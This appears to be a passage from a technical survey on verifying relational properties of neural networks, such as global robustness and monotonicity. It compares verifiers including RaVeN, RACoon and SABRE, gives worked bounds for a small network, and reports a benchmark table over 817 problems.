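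In the digit-string test described earlier, but with a ReLU network and ε = 0.25, RaVeN proved that on average at most 10 of the 20 digits could be misread. MNBaB and α,β-CROWN, which analyzed each digit separately without using the fact that all the digits share one perturbation, could only prove limits of 18 and 18.5. RaVeN took about 5 seconds, and the other two took 209 and 186 seconds.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested monotonicity around individual inputs, using a tanh network and census data. For small input ranges, RaVeN verified 92% of the monotonic features and a specialised verifier called Pasado verified 94%. For the largest range, RaVeN verified 66% and Pasado 2%. RaVeN took 4.2 seconds and Pasado 36.7. DiffPoly alone, without the final optimization, took 0.9 seconds and performed about as well as Pasado.

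Difference tracking takes more computation than linking only the inputs. On the largest CIFAR10 network, RaVeN took 185 seconds per batch of five images, compared with 16 seconds for the input-output formulation. The solver accounted for most of RaVeN's time. The number of differences also grows with the number of copies, since k copies form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five images and 190 for 20 digits.

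Banerjee and Singh's verifier RACoon, also from 2024, implements the joint slope tuning described earlier. It links the copies without bounding their differences, so the bound for g still can't fall below 1.

### Splitting on the sign of a difference

Difference bounds also have relaxation errors, which branch and bound can reduce. SABRE, which Fukuda and colleagues published in August 2026, splits on the sign of the difference Δz between two corresponding neurons, considering the cases Δz ≥ 0 and Δz ≤ 0 separately. RABBit, the 2024 verifier for shared perturbations, instead splits on the sign of a neuron in one copy of the network.

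SABRE's split leaves one of the two triangles in each case, and linear bounds can describe a triangle exactly. If Δz ranges over [−r, r], the two lines enclose an area of 2r², while the triangles have a total area of r². The split therefore removes the half of the enclosed area that no pair of inputs can reach.

In the small network of Wang and colleagues, splitting on the signs of Δz₁ and Δz₂, the input differences of the two hidden neurons, gives exact bounds on the output difference. If Δz₁ ≥ 0 and Δz₂ ≤ 0, the last ReLU's input difference is at most Δz₁ − Δz₂, which is at most 0.2. In the other three cases it is at most 0.15. The output difference is therefore at most 0.2, and by symmetry at least −0.2.

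The same kind of split never improves the bound for g. If x − x′ = 0.1, the signs of both neurons' differences are already fixed, but the triangles still allow differences of 0.1 and −0.1, which give an output difference of 0.2. Including the separate relaxations of the neurons doesn't change this. SABRE's method therefore cannot prove δ = 0.15 for g, although the property holds. Splitting on the signs of the neurons in each copy would prove it, as an earlier section showed.

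In a small example from Fukuda and colleagues, splitting on a difference bounds the output difference by [−0.067, 0.15], which is tighter than the [−0.15, 0.15] from splitting on one copy's neuron. The tighter interval probably describes only one of the split's two cases. Swapping the copies turns one case into the other, so the other case would give [−0.15, 0.067], and the two together would again cover [−0.15, 0.15]. If so, the split makes each case easier but doesn't yet improve the overall bound.

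### SABRE on 817 problems

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems. SABRE runs RaVeN first and splits only if RaVeN fails. For comparison, they built two versions that split on neurons in a single copy, one of which chooses neurons much as RABBit does. The last two columns of the table count only the problems that RaVeN did not solve, and the column for single-copy splitting lists the RABBit-like version's result first.

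| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Time limit | RaVeN | Added by single-copy splitting | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 305 | 230 | 7 minutes | 42 | 12 and 9 | 67 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 10 minutes | 31 | 23 and 27 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 10 minutes | 23 | 6 and 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR10 | 4,862 | 158 | 30 to 120 minutes | 10 | 28 and 31 | 23 |
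| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 6,287 | 117 | 30 to 120 minutes | 9 | 24 and 23 | 33 |
| Total | | 817 | | 115 | 93 and 98 | 204 |

With RaVeN's 115 problems included, SABRE solved 319 of the 817, or 39%. The versions with single-copy splitting solved 208 and 213. SABRE found neither a proof nor a real counterexample within the time limit for the other 498 problems, some of which may violate the property.

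SABRE was also faster on most benchmarks. On the collision-avoidance problems that at least one splitting method solved, it used an average of 34% of the time limit, or about two and a half minutes. The other two versions used 88% and 89%, or just over six minutes. On CIFAR10 SABRE was slightly slower, using 75% of the limit compared with 72% and 69% for the other two.

The choice of neuron matters as well as the kind of split. SABRE estimates how much each possible split would improve the output bound by summing one term per neuron. When Fukuda and colleagues replaced this estimate with a random choice, the number of added problems fell from 204 to 116. The random choice still added more problems overall than either version with single-copy splitting, but it did worse than both on CIFAR10 and the traffic signs.

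On CIFAR10, SABRE did worse than the other versions at the smallest input differences. For ε = 1/256 it added 5 problems while the others added 16 each, but for ε = 3/256 it added 8 while the others added 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues explain that splitting on differences has less to improve when the input differences are small, and that this network has many unstable neurons. The formula for the relaxation error supports the first explanation, because the error shrinks with the range of Δz. The unstable neurons in each copy keep their full gaps, so splitting on them can help more.

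In the digit and CIFAR10 tests, both inputs lie in a small box around one image, four to eight times as wide as ε. By the argument in the section on interval bounds, using exact bounds on each copy would therefore loosen the bound on the difference by at most a factor of four to eight. Over all possible images, with pixel values from 0 to 1, that factor could reach 86 to 256 for the same values of ε. The results don't show how SABRE would perform over that larger range.

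SABRE solves a linear program for each case, so it examined only about 20 to 120 cases per solved problem on average. It also remains incomplete because fixing the sign of every difference doesn't fix the states of the neurons, as g illustrates. Fukuda and colleagues plan to combine both kinds of split, but write that deciding when to switch between them is not trivial.
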